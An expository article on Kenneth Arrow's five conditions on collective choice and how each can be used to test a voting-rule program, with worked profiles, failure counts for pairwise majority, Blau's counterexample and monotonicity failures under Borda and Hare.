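# Arrow's five conditions on collective choice and how each one tests a voting program

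## Ballots, voting rules and Arrow's five conditions

Social choice theory is the study of methods for turning several people's preferences into one collective decision. The same mathematics applies to elections, a committee ranking grant proposals, and a government comparing ways of dividing income. Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France, and later writers, studied the properties of particular voting methods. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the American economist Kenneth Arrow instead began with five conditions that a reasonable method ought to meet. He proved that no method meets all five when there are three or more alternatives.

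Computers now carry out many voting methods, and a program can contain mistakes that the method on paper does not. Beckert, Bormer and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Voting Rule Verification*, applied software-checking tools to several voting rules and concluded that errors in such rules are easy to make. One of the rules was the single transferable vote that the Conference on Automated Deduction uses to elect its trustees, whose properties can be upset by a seemingly harmless revision. Arrow's conditions are precise enough to work as tests of a voting program. A tester can give the program some ballots and check whether the ranking it returns meets the condition.

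### Three voters, three alternatives

The options that voters rank are the *alternatives*. They may be candidates, policies or anything else, and the letters x, y and z will stand for them. A *ballot* is one voter's ranking of the alternatives, and a ballot without ties is *strict*. A *profile* is a list of ballots, one for each voter. Here is a profile with three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
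|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | x | y | z |
| 3 | y | z | x |

The list keeps its order so that each ballot stays matched to its voter. Most voting rules ignore who cast which ballot, but one of Arrow's conditions concerns the power of a particular voter, and it can't be tested from a count of how many voters cast each kind of ballot.

Three alternatives allow six strict ballots, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 strict profiles. Arrow also let voters declare ties, which raises the number of possible ballots to 13 and the number of profiles to 2,197.

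A *social ranking* is the collective ranking that a voting rule produces from the ballots. Like a ballot, it may contain ties: "x first, y second, z third" is a social ranking, and so is "x and y tied, z below them". Arrow required a social ranking to be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of alternatives. It must also be transitive: if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Transitivity rules out cycles, in which x is above y, y above z and z above x.

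A *social welfare function* is a rule that gives a social ranking for each profile. For three voters with strict ballots over three alternatives, the whole function can be written as a table of 216 rows, each pairing a profile with its social ranking. A *social choice function* gives only a winner or a set of winners for each profile. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) uses functions of this second type and allows several winners because some ties have no fair resolution.

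A social ranking shows how the losing alternatives compare with one another, which a list of winners does not. Arrow wanted the full ranking because he pictured a community that ranks all the alternatives once and then, on each occasion, chooses the highest-ranked one available. He therefore stated his conditions for social welfare functions, which produce rankings, so a tester can apply them word for word only to a program that returns a ranking. The conditions need rewording for a program that announces only a winner. For instance, Endriss and Schmidtlein's version of non-imposition requires every alternative to be the sole winner in at least one profile.

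### Four voting rules

Plurality, Borda, pairwise majority and Hare are well known and differ enough to show most of what can happen in a test. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) defines each as a method that returns a full social ranking, the form Arrow's conditions call for.

*Plurality* ranks the alternatives by the number of ballots that put them first.

*Borda* assigns points by position, and the totals determine the ranking. With three alternatives, a first place gets 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Pandit and Cutrone award 3, 2 and 1 instead. This adds one point per ballot to every alternative, so the ranking stays the same, but a tester comparing raw scores from two Borda programs needs to account for the difference.

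*Pairwise majority* compares the alternatives two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* defines x as standing at least as high as y exactly when at least as many voters weakly prefer x to y as weakly prefer y to x. A voter weakly prefers x to y if they like x at least as much as y. On strict ballots, the alternative that more voters place higher goes above the other, and equal numbers make a tie.

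*Hare*, commonly known as instant runoff, removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes, moves the remaining alternatives up on each ballot, and counts first places again. It repeats this until no alternatives remain. The social ranking is the reverse of the order of elimination. When several alternatives share the lowest count, Pandit and Cutrone's version removes them all at once, and they tie in the ranking.

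On the profile above the four rules give these results:

| Rule | Working | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places: x 2, y 1, z 0 | x, then y, then z |
| Borda | Points: x 4, y 4, z 1 | x and y tied, then z |
| Pairwise majority | x beats y 2–1, x beats z 2–1, y beats z 3–0 | x, then y, then z |
| Hare | z goes out with 0 first places, then y with 1 against 2 | x, then y, then z |

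The Borda count gives a different result because voter 3 ranks x last. That ballot gives y two more points than x, which cancels x's lead from the other two ballots.

Changing a single ballot causes a much more serious problem, a majority cycle. Suppose voter 2 now ranks z first, x second and y third. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 3 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so these two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Arrow opened his 1950 paper with ballots of this pattern, which Condorcet had discovered in the eighteenth century. Plurality, Borda and Hare all return a three-way tie here, which is a valid ranking. Pairwise majority returns no ranking, so in Arrow's strict sense it is not a social welfare function once there are three voters and three alternatives.

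### The rule and the program

The *intended rule* is the voting rule that the programmers set out to implement, and the *program* is the code they wrote. A rule, by definition, gives an answer for every profile, and always the same answer for the same profile. A program does not necessarily do either. Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, in *Automated Verification for Functional and Relational Properties of Voting Rules*, treat a program as if it were the rule only by assuming that it is total (it finishes on every input) and deterministic (it gives the same output each time for the same input).

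A voting program that breaks ties at random is not deterministic and may return two different rankings for the same profile. In their simulations, Pandit and Cutrone broke certain first-round ties this way for one of their other rules, a runoff between the two leading alternatives. A tester comparing two elections could then wrongly attribute to the ballots a change that came from the random number generator. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, deal with randomised rules by counting the random bits as part of the profile. A tester can do much the same by fixing the random seed and recording it with the ballots.

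Once the rule and the program are distinguished, testers can check whether the program meets a given condition and whether it behaves as its intended rule should. A program can pass either check and fail the other.

A program that implements Borda correctly fails the independence condition, because Borda itself fails it, and no programmer can fix that without abandoning Borda. If a bug makes the program output voter 1's ballot as the social ranking, the program passes the independence test, because the order of x and y in the output then depends only on how voter 1 ranks them. Passing the test is therefore a sign of a bug in a program that is meant to implement Borda.

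Tests of the five conditions can also fail to detect that a program implements the wrong rule. Plurality and Borda both satisfy admissibility, monotonicity, non-imposition and non-dictatorship, and both violate independence, so a program that used plurality where the specification called for Borda would produce the expected passes and failures. The three-voter profile above exposes the error, because Borda should tie x and y and plurality does not.

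Not every profile distinguishes between voting rules. Plurality and Hare, with ties treated as Pandit and Cutrone treat them, agree on all 216 strict profiles for three voters and three alternatives. If one alternative has two first places and another has one, eliminating the third moves no votes. In the remaining cases, Hare eliminates the alternatives with the fewest first places at the same time. The two rules also agree on every strict profile with four voters. With five voters, they differ when the first places split 2, 2 and 1. Plurality leaves the two leaders tied, while Hare eliminates the third alternative and transfers its one ballot, which puts one of the leaders ahead.

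### The five conditions

Arrow's conditions, in his order and close to his wording, are these:

1. **Admissibility.** The social welfare function gives a social ranking for every admissible profile.
2. **Monotonicity.** If x rises or does not fall in each voter's ranking, with no other change in those rankings, and x was above y in the social ranking before, then x is still above y.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If every voter orders the alternatives in a given set the same way in two profiles, then the social choice from that set is the same in both.
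4. **Non-imposition.** There is no pair of distinct alternatives x and y such that the social ranking puts x at least as high as y whatever the voters' rankings are.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter such that, for all x and y, whenever that voter prefers x to y the social ranking puts x above y, regardless of the other voters' rankings.

Later authors call the first condition *unrestricted domain*. Arrow called the second, monotonicity, "positive association of social and individual values", and the fourth, non-imposition, "the condition of citizens' sovereignty". The 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* has four conditions. It replaces monotonicity and non-imposition with unanimity, which requires the social ranking to place x above y whenever every voter does.

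Arrow's admissibility condition is now called unrestricted domain, and its content has changed slightly. Arrow called a profile admissible if it fit whatever was known in advance about the voters' preferences, and he required only that the range of such profiles be wide enough. The modern condition, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), covers every list of rankings, including those with ties. A program for an election that permits only strict ballots may therefore satisfy the 1950 wording but not the modern one. Arrow also defined a social welfare function as one whose output is a proper ranking, whereas the encyclopedia lists that requirement as a separate condition, Social Ordering, so in the 1950 version a program fails admissibility if it returns either nothing or a cycle.

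Arrow stated independence for a set of any size, but the case that matters in practice is a set of two. The social order of x and y must then depend only on how each voter orders x and y. Arrow also deliberately used the words "at least as high as" in the fourth condition. With that wording, a rule that always leaves x and y tied counts as imposed, because no ballots could put y strictly above x.

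### What a test can prove and what it can refute

Abramowitz and Mattei state one demand on outcomes, "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal", and one on rules, "The rule must be Pareto-efficient". (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative exists that every voter likes better.) A rule may produce such an outcome in one election and fail to in another, so the first election can satisfy the demand on outcomes while the rule violates the demand on rules. Arrow's five conditions are all demands on rules. How much a tester can learn from a few elections about whether a rule meets a condition depends on the condition's logical form.

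Beckert and colleagues call a profile together with its result an *evaluation*, and they call a property *functional* if an observer can check it on each evaluation separately. Admissibility is functional because the tester can submit a profile and check whether the result is a complete and transitive ranking.

A *relational* property compares two evaluations. Monotonicity is relational because testing whether raising x hurts it requires the results for one profile and for a second in which x has moved up. Independence is also relational. Its two profiles must agree on how each voter orders x and y, but may differ in everything else. Some conditions outside Arrow's list need three evaluations. Under the consistency criterion, for example, if two groups of voters would elect the same alternative when voting separately, they must also elect it when voting together.

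Admissibility, monotonicity and independence are *universal* conditions, meaning that each makes a claim about every profile or every pair of profiles of a certain sort. One counterexample is enough to refute such a condition, but a sample without a counterexample does not strictly prove it, however large the sample, because the tester may not have tried the profiles that violate it.

Non-imposition and non-dictatorship, by contrast, are *existential* conditions, which require that certain profiles exist. Fishburn (1973) introduced this distinction when he sorted the conditions of social choice theory by their form, and Beckert and colleagues adopted it from him. Fishburn also remarked that many existential conditions are the negations of simple universal ones, which is useful for non-dictatorship. "Voter 1 is a dictator" is the universal claim that voter 1 gets his way on every pair in every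 profile, so one profile in which he does not is enough to refute it. Non-dictatorship requires such a profile, called a *witness*, for each voter.

In the first profile, the plurality program ranked x above y and y above z. Voter 3 preferred y to x, so voter 3 is not a dictator. To prove non-imposition, the tester must see each alternative ranked strictly above each other one, which makes six ordered pairs. This ranking supplies three of them: x above y, x above z and y above z. If the tester swaps x and z on every ballot and runs the program again, the ranking is z, y, x, which supplies the other three. These two elections prove non-imposition for a plurality program with three voters and three alternatives. They don't rule out voter 1 or voter 2 as a dictator, because both agreed with the outcome each time.

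When a test finds no witness, the rule may still violate the condition. Endriss and Schmidtlein measure this difficulty by a condition's *dimensionality*, roughly the number of profiles that one may have to inspect to show that a rule violates it. Independence has dimensionality two. Non-dictatorship has the largest dimensionality possible, the total number of profiles. They imagine an observer who cannot tell whether a rule always elects voter 1's favourite or does so in all profiles but one. In the worst case, the observer has to look at every profile. With three voters and strict ballots over three alternatives, there are 216 profiles, and even if voter 1's favourite wins in 215 of them, the observer must check the last one to know whether voter 1 is a dictator. Non-imposition has the same dimensionality, for the same reason.

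| Condition | Kind | What refutes it | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Universal, functional | One profile that gets no social ranking | Every profile, or reasoning |
| Monotonicity | Universal, relational | Two profiles in which x rises on the ballots and loses its place above y | Every such pair of profiles, or reasoning |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Universal, relational | Two profiles with the same votes on x and y but a different social order of x and y | Every such pair of profiles, or reasoning |
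| Non-imposition | Existential | Every profile, or reasoning | For each ordered pair of alternatives, one profile that puts the first strictly above the second |
| Non-dictatorship | Existential | Every profile, or reasoning | For each voter, one profile that denies that voter a strict preference |

Sampling can therefore fill only one of the last two columns for any given condition. A tester who runs ten thousand random elections and finds no breach of monotonicity should report that none appeared, not that the program is monotonic. If z never finishes above x in those elections, the tester has reason to suspect that the program imposes this result, but has not shown that it does.

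Admissibility is the natural condition to test first, because a program can crash on an empty ballot file or run forever on a tie. Theorists treat it differently from Arrow's other conditions and, for rules, can take it for granted. Fishburn counted the range of permitted profiles as a *structural* condition, part of the setting in which one defines a function rather than a restriction on how the function behaves. Abramowitz and Mattei go further and call universal domain "positively trivial", since a rule by their definition assigns an outcome to every profile. Endriss and Schmidtlein do not count it among the axioms.

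"Reasoning" in the table covers any method that settles the matter without running the elections one by one. Sometimes reading the source code is enough. If the program reads only the first ballot and prints it, voter 1 is a dictator, and the 216 runs are unnecessary. Software tools can do the same work on a larger scale. In their 2017 chapter, Beckert and colleagues describe bounded model checking, in which a tool translates the program and the condition into one logical formula and then searches all inputs up to a chosen size for a counterexample. If it finds none, the condition is proved for inputs up to that size.

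There is no guarantee beyond this bound. Beckert and colleagues defend the restriction by observing that typical faults already show up in small instances. This is plausible for errors in the elimination order or the treatment of ties, but less so for faults related to scale. A program that keeps its totals in signed 16-bit integers will handle three voters correctly and go wrong when some alternative receives its 32,768th vote.

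## Admissibility: does the program return a ranking for every permitted profile?

Arrow tied admissibility to what one assumes in advance about people's preferences, so his first condition has no definite content until someone writes those assumptions down. In a test of a program, the tester has to do this.

Arrow's own example came from economics. Two people divide ten units of each of two goods, and each cares only about their own share and always prefers more. Person 1 can get 5 units of the first good and 1 of the second, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and person 2 gets the rest. These assumptions don't rule out any ranking of the three divisions, because moving from one division to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other. With ties allowed, each person has 13 possible rankings, so all 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of rankings are admissible.

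A fourth division could give person 1 six units of one good and four of the other. That is more of both goods than person 1 gets in any of the other three divisions, so person 1 must rank it first and person 2 must rank it last. Four alternatives have 75 possible rankings, which makes 5,625 pairs of rankings for two people, but only 169 of those pairs are admissible. A program that crashed on the other 5,456 would still meet Arrow's 1950 condition, but it would fail the modern one, unrestricted domain.

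According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's reason for this arrangement was that people choose a rule before they know the preferences it will have to handle, and the less they know, the more profiles the rule must cover. Those who run an election usually know nothing about the voters' preferences beyond what the ballot form allows. The permitted profiles for an election program should therefore normally be all those that voters could produce by filling in the form correctly.

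Arrow's framework fixes the number of voters and the set of alternatives. Most programs accept any number of either, so one program represents a family of social welfare functions. Passing with three voters and three alternatives does not show that the program will pass with four voters.

### Which ballots to permit

A fourth alternative raises the number of strict ballots from 6 to 24 and the number of strict profiles for three voters from 216 to 13,824.

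Allowing ties raises these numbers. The 13 ballots for three alternatives are the six strict ones, three with two alternatives tied for first, three with two tied for last, and one with all three tied. For four alternatives there are 75 ballots, and three voters can produce 421,875 profiles. Pandit and Cutrone assume that unrestricted domain is satisfied in their simulations, but they draw only strict ballots, so a program could match all their results and still crash on a ballot with a tie.

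Arrow observed that most real elections do not require a voter's entire list, but his conditions apply to rankings that compare every pair. The usual way to complete a partial ballot is to treat the unlisted alternatives as tied below the listed ones. With three alternatives, there are then 16 ways to fill in the form, including leaving it blank, but only 10 different rankings, since listing x and y gives the same ranking as listing x, y and z. The tester should submit both the short and the full ballot, because the program ought to give the same result for each. If the program instead treats an unlisted alternative as one on which the voter has no opinion, the ballot leaves some pairs uncompared, and Arrow's conditions do not apply to it as they stand.

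### Running the test

After deciding which ballots are permitted, the tester generates profiles from them, all possible ones if there are few, and makes three checks on each profile.

The program must stop. Waiting cannot prove that a program will never finish, so the tester sets a generous time limit and investigates any run that exceeds it. Ties cause many of these failures. Suppose a program for the Hare rule removes an alternative only when that alternative alone has the fewest first places. With three voters and three alternatives, the loop never ends if the voters have three different favourites, because all the alternatives tie, or if they share a favourite, because the other two tie on zero. These cases make up 72 of the 216 strict profiles, so a few random elections would probably expose the bug.

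The program must also give the same answer each time it runs on the same profile. Ranked Pairs, another rule that Pandit and Cutrone simulate, sorts the pairwise victories by size and accepts them in turn, skipping any that would complete a cycle. They break ties between equally large victories at random. When x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one, the rule accepts whichever two victories come up first. The ranking is equally likely to be x, y, z; y, z, x; or z, x, y. A second run has a one in three chance of matching the first, so a single repetition is weak evidence that a program is deterministic. Ten runs would all match by chance only once in 19,683 attempts. If the program does break ties at random, the tester should fix the seed, as before, or have the program report the tie instead.

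Finally, the output must be a ranking. If the program prints an ordered list, with tied alternatives grouped together, the tester only needs to check that every alternative appears exactly once, because the format guarantees transitivity. If it returns a table of comparisons, the tester must check completeness on every pair of alternatives and transitivity on every ordered triple. Three alternatives give only 27 such triples, counting repeats.

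A program that ranks by numerical scores passes this check almost automatically, because numbers are already ordered. It can fail when a score isn't a number. Suppose a Borda program averages each alternative's points over the ballots that list it. If no ballot lists an alternative, the program divides zero by zero, and in many programming languages the result is a special value that is neither greater than, less than nor equal to anything. The comparison is then incomplete, and a sorting routine may put that alternative anywhere.

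### Pairwise majority with three voters

Of the four rules introduced earlier, only pairwise majority inherently fails this test. It produces a cycle instead of a ranking for 12 of the 216 strict profiles, including the earlier example.

With three voters and three alternatives, majority rule produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles of strict ballots, or 5.6 percent. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Each victory needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A voter with a strict ranking can support at most two of the victories, because supporting all three would make the ranking itself a cycle. The three voters can therefore supply six votes only if each supports exactly two victories and each opposes a different one. Their ballots must then be x, y, z and y, z, x and z, x, y, which can be assigned to the voters in six ways. The opposite cycle uses the other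 three ballots and accounts for six more profiles. Pandit and Cutrone's simulation of 10,000 profiles gave 5.54 percent.

That figure assumes impartial culture, under which each voter is equally likely to hold any strict ranking. Pandit and Cutrone also used a model in which each possible tally of ballots is equally likely, regardless of who cast which. With three voters and six possible ballots, there are 56 tallies, two of them cyclic, so the failure rate drops to 3.57 percent. Because a rule's failure rate depends on the generator, a reported rate means little unless the generator is named.

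A cycle makes the winner depend on the order of the comparisons. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a procedure Charles Plott studied in 1973, which divides the alternatives into groups, chooses from each group, and then chooses among the alternatives chosen. With the cycle above, the groups {x, y} and {y, z} leave x and y, and x wins. The groups {x, z} and {y, z} leave z and y, and y wins. The groups {x, y} and {x, z} leave x and z, and z wins. Whoever draws up the groups can therefore pick the result.

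Sorting can hide a cycle. Suppose a program uses a standard insertion sort and compares two alternatives at a time by majority preference. If it reads the alternatives in the order x, y, z, it finds x above y, then y above z, and stops without comparing x with z. It prints x, y, z. If it reads them in the order y, z, x, it prints y, z, x for the same ballots. Both lists pass the ranking check, although in each a majority prefers the last alternative to the first. Changing the order in which the program reads the alternatives is an easy way to catch this.

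A search for cycles alone would miss most failures once ties are possible. Suppose there are two voters, one ranking x, y, z from best to worst and the other ranking y, z, x. Both prefer y to z, but they split on the other two pairs, so x ties with y and with z. This is not a cycle, but it is not a ranking either, because two alternatives that both tie with x should also tie with each other. With four voters and strict ballots, a full cycle is impossible. It would need three victories of at least three votes each, or nine votes, but each ballot can support only two of the three victories, for a total of eight. Yet 396 of the 1,296 profiles (30.6 percent) give no ranking. Pandit and Cutrone got 30.69 percent in their simulation. Their rate falls as even-sized electorates grow and exact ties become rarer, reaching 9.19 percent with 10,000 voters.

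With three voters under impartial culture, the simulated rate of cycles rises from 5.54 percent for three alternatives to 17.12 percent for four and 48.93 percent for six. Some of these profiles have a clear winner, because one alternative can beat all the others while three of the others form a cycle beneath it. A program that announces only the winner would not reveal this cycle. Pandit and Cutrone say that their figures exceed those of an older study because of such bottom cycles, since the older study counted only elections without a clear winner.

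### How the permitted ballots change the verdict

Suppose the alternatives x, y and z lie in that order along a line, as political candidates may lie from left to right. A ballot is *single-peaked* along that line if the voter has a favourite point and, on each side of it, likes alternatives less the further away they lie. Four of the six strict ballots are single-peaked: x, y, z; y, x, z; y, z, x; and z, y, x. The other two put y last.

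Pairwise majority always returns a ranking on these ballots when the number of voters is odd. The only permitted ballot with x above y is x, y, z. If a majority prefers x to y, that majority has cast this ballot, so the social ranking is x, y, z. Likewise, if a majority prefers z to y, the ranking is z, y, x. Otherwise y beats x and z and comes first, and the vote between x and z decides second and third place. Duncan Black proved the result for any number of alternatives in 1948 and showed that the winner is the median voter's favourite.

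All ballots must be single-peaked on the same line. A generator that draws a new line for each voter will produce all six strict ballots, and cycles will return. The number of voters must also be odd, because x, y, z and y, z, x, the two ballots that produced ties without a ranking, are both single-peaked. The encyclopedia describes Hervé Moulin's remedy of adding one fixed "phantom" ballot that is itself single-peaked. Adding the phantom ballot y, x, z to those two ballots gives the ranking y, x, z.

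Here is what happens to pairwise majority with three voters and three alternatives under each choice of ballots:

| Permitted ballots | Number of ballots | Profiles | Profiles with no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and single-peaked along x, y, z | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| Strict | 6 | 216 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Possibly incomplete, unlisted alternatives tied last | 10 | 1,000 | 156 (15.6%) |
| Ties allowed anywhere | 13 | 2,197 | 300 (13.7%) |

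Only 12 of the 300 failures in the last row are full cycles. The other 288 involve at least one tie in the majority comparisons, and a check for cycles alone would miss them.

A restriction can also apply to combinations of ballots. If at least two of the three voters must cast the same strict ballot, each voter can still hold any of the six rankings, but only 96 of the 216 profiles can occur. Majority always returns the shared ballot. On this set it also respects unanimity, satisfies independence and has no dictator, as the encyclopedia points out. A tester who generated only these profiles would see majority pass conditions that it cannot all pass in general.

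### Blau's Glutton

Julian Blau used a restriction of this sort in 1957 to show that Arrow's theorem, as first stated, was false. Eichinger (2009), in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, sets out the example. There are at least three voters, one of them named Glutton, and four alternatives, here x, y, z and w. Two limits apply to the ballots:

- Every voter ranks w either above all of x, y and z or below all of them, and may order x, y and z in any way.
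- If Glutton ranks w first, all the others rank it last. If Glutton ranks w last, all the others rank it first.

The social ranking copies Glutton's order of x, y and z, and it places w where the majority, meaning everyone except Glutton, places it.

The output is always a ranking because w goes above or below the other three as a block. Independence holds because the order of x and y depends only on how Glutton orders them, and the order of w and x depends only on how the voters order those two. The rule is not imposed, since any alternative can come out above any other. There is no dictator, because Glutton always loses on w, and each of the others loses to Glutton on x and y whenever they disagree. Monotonicity holds for x, y and z because the rule follows Glutton there. It holds vacuously for w, because the other voters can raise w only if Glutton lowers it. No two permitted profiles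 differ by an unopposed rise in w, so a tester would have no such pair to run.

With three voters and strict ballots, Blau's limits allow 432 of the 13,824 possible profiles. A program that implemented his rule would pass every test on those 432. A larger sample from the same generator would not reveal failures on the other profiles.

The second limit looks contrived, and with an odd number of voters the rule passes without it. The first limit is easy to impose by mistake. Suppose w is "none of the above", and the generator shuffles the other three candidates and then puts w at the top or the bottom. It can produce 1,728 profiles, one in eight of the total, and the rule meets all five conditions on them. But real voters will put "none of the above" in the middle, between the candidates they accept and those they don't. Suppose Glutton votes x, y, z, w and the other two voters vote y, w, x,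 z. The program puts x above y because Glutton does, y above w because all three voters do, and w above x because two of them do. The result is a cycle, and the generator could never have produced the profile that causes it.

Arrow's 1950 theorem required only three alternatives among which the voters are free to choose in any way, and x, y and z meet that requirement. Blau corrected the theorem by requiring more disagreement among the permitted profiles. *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice* (Holliday and Kelley, 2020) describes the corrected theorem as assuming that every profile is permitted.

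Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but objected that Blau's revised theorem rested on far stronger assumptions than Arrow's and so lost much of its practical significance. He thought the essence of Arrow's argument survived almost unchanged. The example gives this view some support, since Glutton is a dictator on x, y and z taken alone, as Arrow's reasoning would lead one to expect. Eichinger adds that Arrow's notion of admissibility is vague, which makes it hard to compare his assumption with Blau's. The dispute matters less for someone testing a program, because the program will receive whatever profiles the voters produce, and a generator that omits some of them can hide a failure whichever theorist is right.

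Later work offers a weaker standard than running every profile, the *free triple property*. Holliday and Kelley define it as the requirement that, for any three alternatives, every combination of rankings the voters could give them appears in some permitted profile. In Blau's example, the triple x, y, z is free but x, y, w is not, since nobody may place w between x and y. According to the encyclopedia, some versions of Arrow's theorem need only this property.

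A tester can measure how many of the possible rankings of each triple a generator covers. Four alternatives contain four triples, and three voters with strict ballots can rank each triple in 216 ways, which makes 864 combinations. Blau's 432 profiles cover 264 of them: all 216 for x, y, z, but only 16 for each triple that includes w. Each profile contributes four combinations, so a generator needs at least 216 profiles to cover all 864. How many random elections this takes is discussed later. Full coverage would expose a gap like Blau's, but it could miss a bug that occurs only on one particular profile.

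## Monotonicity: does raising an alternative ever hurt it?

A program can return a ranking for every permitted profile and still lower an alternative because some voters raised it. Arrow's second condition rules this out. If x is above y in the social ranking, and some voters then move x up on their ballots and change nothing else, x must stay above y. Arrow was trying to describe social "welfare" and not "illfare", so he wanted the social ranking to respond positively, or at least not negatively, to changes in the voters' values.

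Monotonicity requires only that raising x doesn't hurt it, so x need not gain anything by rising. A program that prints x, y, z whatever the ballots contain is monotonic, and so is one that copies voter 1's ballot. They fail the tests for non-imposition and non-dictatorship, respectively.

"Nothing else" means that the other alternatives keep their order among themselves. A voter who changes y, z, x to x, y, z has only raised x, but one who changes it to x, z, y has also reversed y and z, so the condition does not cover that change. A test script that raises x by swapping it with the first-place alternative can reverse other alternatives in this way and report a breach where there is none.

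Most writing on elections uses a version of monotonicity that concerns only the winner: if x wins and then rises on some ballots, x still wins. Condition 2 is stricter for a program that returns rankings. It implies the winner-only version, because a sole winner that stays above every other alternative still wins. But a program can satisfy the winner-only version and still violate Condition 2. Suppose a plurality program puts the right winner first but, through a sorting error, lists the losers from fewest first-place votes to most. Three voters rank z first, and a fourth votes y, x, z. The program prints z, x, y. If the fourth voter moves x to the top, it prints z, y, x. The winner is z both times, but x has dropped below y because a voter raised it.

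*Maskin monotonicity* is much stronger than Arrow's condition. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Munie, Tang and Shoham, 2009) defines it to mean that a winner must keep winning as long as no voter newly ranks anything above it, even if voters reorder the other alternatives. Only 17 of the roughly 150 quadrillion social choice functions for two voters and three candidates satisfy it. Plurality and Borda do not, so a tester who used it in place of Arrow's condition would reject correct programs.

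### Running the test

The tester runs the program on a profile and stores the social ranking. The tester then picks one ballot and an alternative x that is not at the top of it, swaps x with the alternative directly above, and runs the program again. Every alternative that was strictly below x in the first social ranking must still be strictly below x in the second. If one is not, the two profiles and their rankings are a complete counterexample.

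Testing one-place moves is enough because any larger change is a series of them. If three voters each raise x by two places, six one-place moves in a row give the same result. If x keeps its lead over y at every step, it still leads at the end, so any breach caused by the whole change must appear in at least one step. A separate test for lowering is also unnecessary. Miller (2012) points out in *Closeness Matters* that a winner who loses by rising and a loser who wins by falling are the same failure with the change reversed.

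The argument holds only if every profile along the way is permitted. The generator described earlier puts "none of the above" either at the top of a ballot or at the bottom, never in between. That alternative can therefore rise only by jumping over all the others at once, and a tester who tried only one-place moves would never raise it.

On a strict ballot with three alternatives, the second can rise one place to first, or the third can rise one place to second. Three voters therefore allow six moves per profile, and the full test makes 216 × 6 = 1,296 comparisons. It needs only 216 runs of the program, since each comparison uses two stored results. If voters may declare ties, the smallest rise takes an alternative from below another to level with it, or from level to above. The 2,197 profiles then give 15,210 comparisons.

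When ballots are incomplete, raising x can also change how the other alternatives compare. If unlisted alternatives count as tied for last, a voter who listed only y and now lists y and then x has raised x above z and changed nothing else, so the comparison is fair. A voter who listed only y and now lists only x has also dropped y into a tie with z, so the comparison is not fair. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) met the same problem with real ballots that named a single candidate, and gives a separate, weaker definition for them. A limit on the number of rankings causes similar trouble. If the form has room for three names out of five, adding x at the top pushes the third name off the ballot and into a tie with the remaining unlisted one.

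### Points in reverse order

This test reveals some faults almost immediately. Suppose a Borda program gives 0 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 2 for a third, but still ranks the highest total first. This can happen when a ballot file records ranks, with 1 for the favourite, and the program reads them as scores. Two voters rank x, y, z and a third ranks z, y, x. The program gives z 4 points, y 3 and x 2, so it prints z, y, x. If the first voter then moves y above x, y loses a point and x gains one, so the program prints z, x, y. Raising y on one ballot has moved it below x in the result.

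Of the 1,296 comparisons for three voters, 576 show a breach like this one. Five comparisons drawn at random would include at least one breach about 95 percent of the time. The other four tests would not reveal the reversal, because the reversed program gets the same results on them as a correct Borda program.

Reversed rankings do reach the public. At the 2019 Eurovision Song Contest, the organisers dismissed the Belarusian jury and replaced its votes with a result calculated from countries with similar voting records. The EBU (2019), the broadcasters' union that runs the contest, later admitted that human error had produced an incorrect aggregate. According to OnEurope, a fan site, the points had gone to the bottom ten songs in the calculated result instead of the top ten, and the correction moved Sweden up to fifth and Norway down to sixth. Wiwibloggs (2019) had already published a fan's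 analysis suggesting a reversal. Israel had received twelve points from the substitute jury and none from any other, while the juries' favourites had received few from it. Raising a song in the source rankings and checking whether its points fell would have revealed the reversal if it happened inside a program, but not if a person read the list from the wrong end.

Other faults appear only on incomplete ballots. The Borda program described earlier, which averages each alternative's points over the ballots that list it, has such a fault. Suppose voter 1 ranks x first, y second and z third, and voter 2 lists only y. The averages are 2 for x, 1.5 for y and 0 for z. If voter 2 adds x in second place, x has 2 points from one ballot and 1 from the other. The added support lowers its average to 1.5, and x drops from first place into a tie with y.

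### How the Hare rule fails

A correct program can fail too, if its intended rule is not monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 17 voters for plurality with a runoff, in which the two alternatives with the most first places go to a final count. With three alternatives and no ties, Hare does the same thing. Two voters change their ballots from y, x, z to x, y, z:

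| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6 voters | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| 5 voters | z, x, y | z, x, y |
| 4 voters | y, z, x | y, z, x |
| 2 voters | y, x, z | x, y, z |
| First places | x 6, y 6, z 5 | x 8, y 4, z 5 |
| Removed first | z | y |
| Final count | x 11, y 6 | z 9, x 8 |
| Social ranking | x, y, z | z, x, y |

The two voters gave x more support, and this made z, their least-liked alternative, win. Their votes had previously gone to y, which x could beat. Without those votes, y was eliminated first, and x lost to z.

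Raising x can hurt it under Hare only by changing its opponent in the final count from y to z. It would do at least as well against y as before, because no voter has moved y above x. For z to replace y, x must take first places from y. Miller notes that moving x from third place to second, or to first on ballots that had z on top, cannot change the winner.

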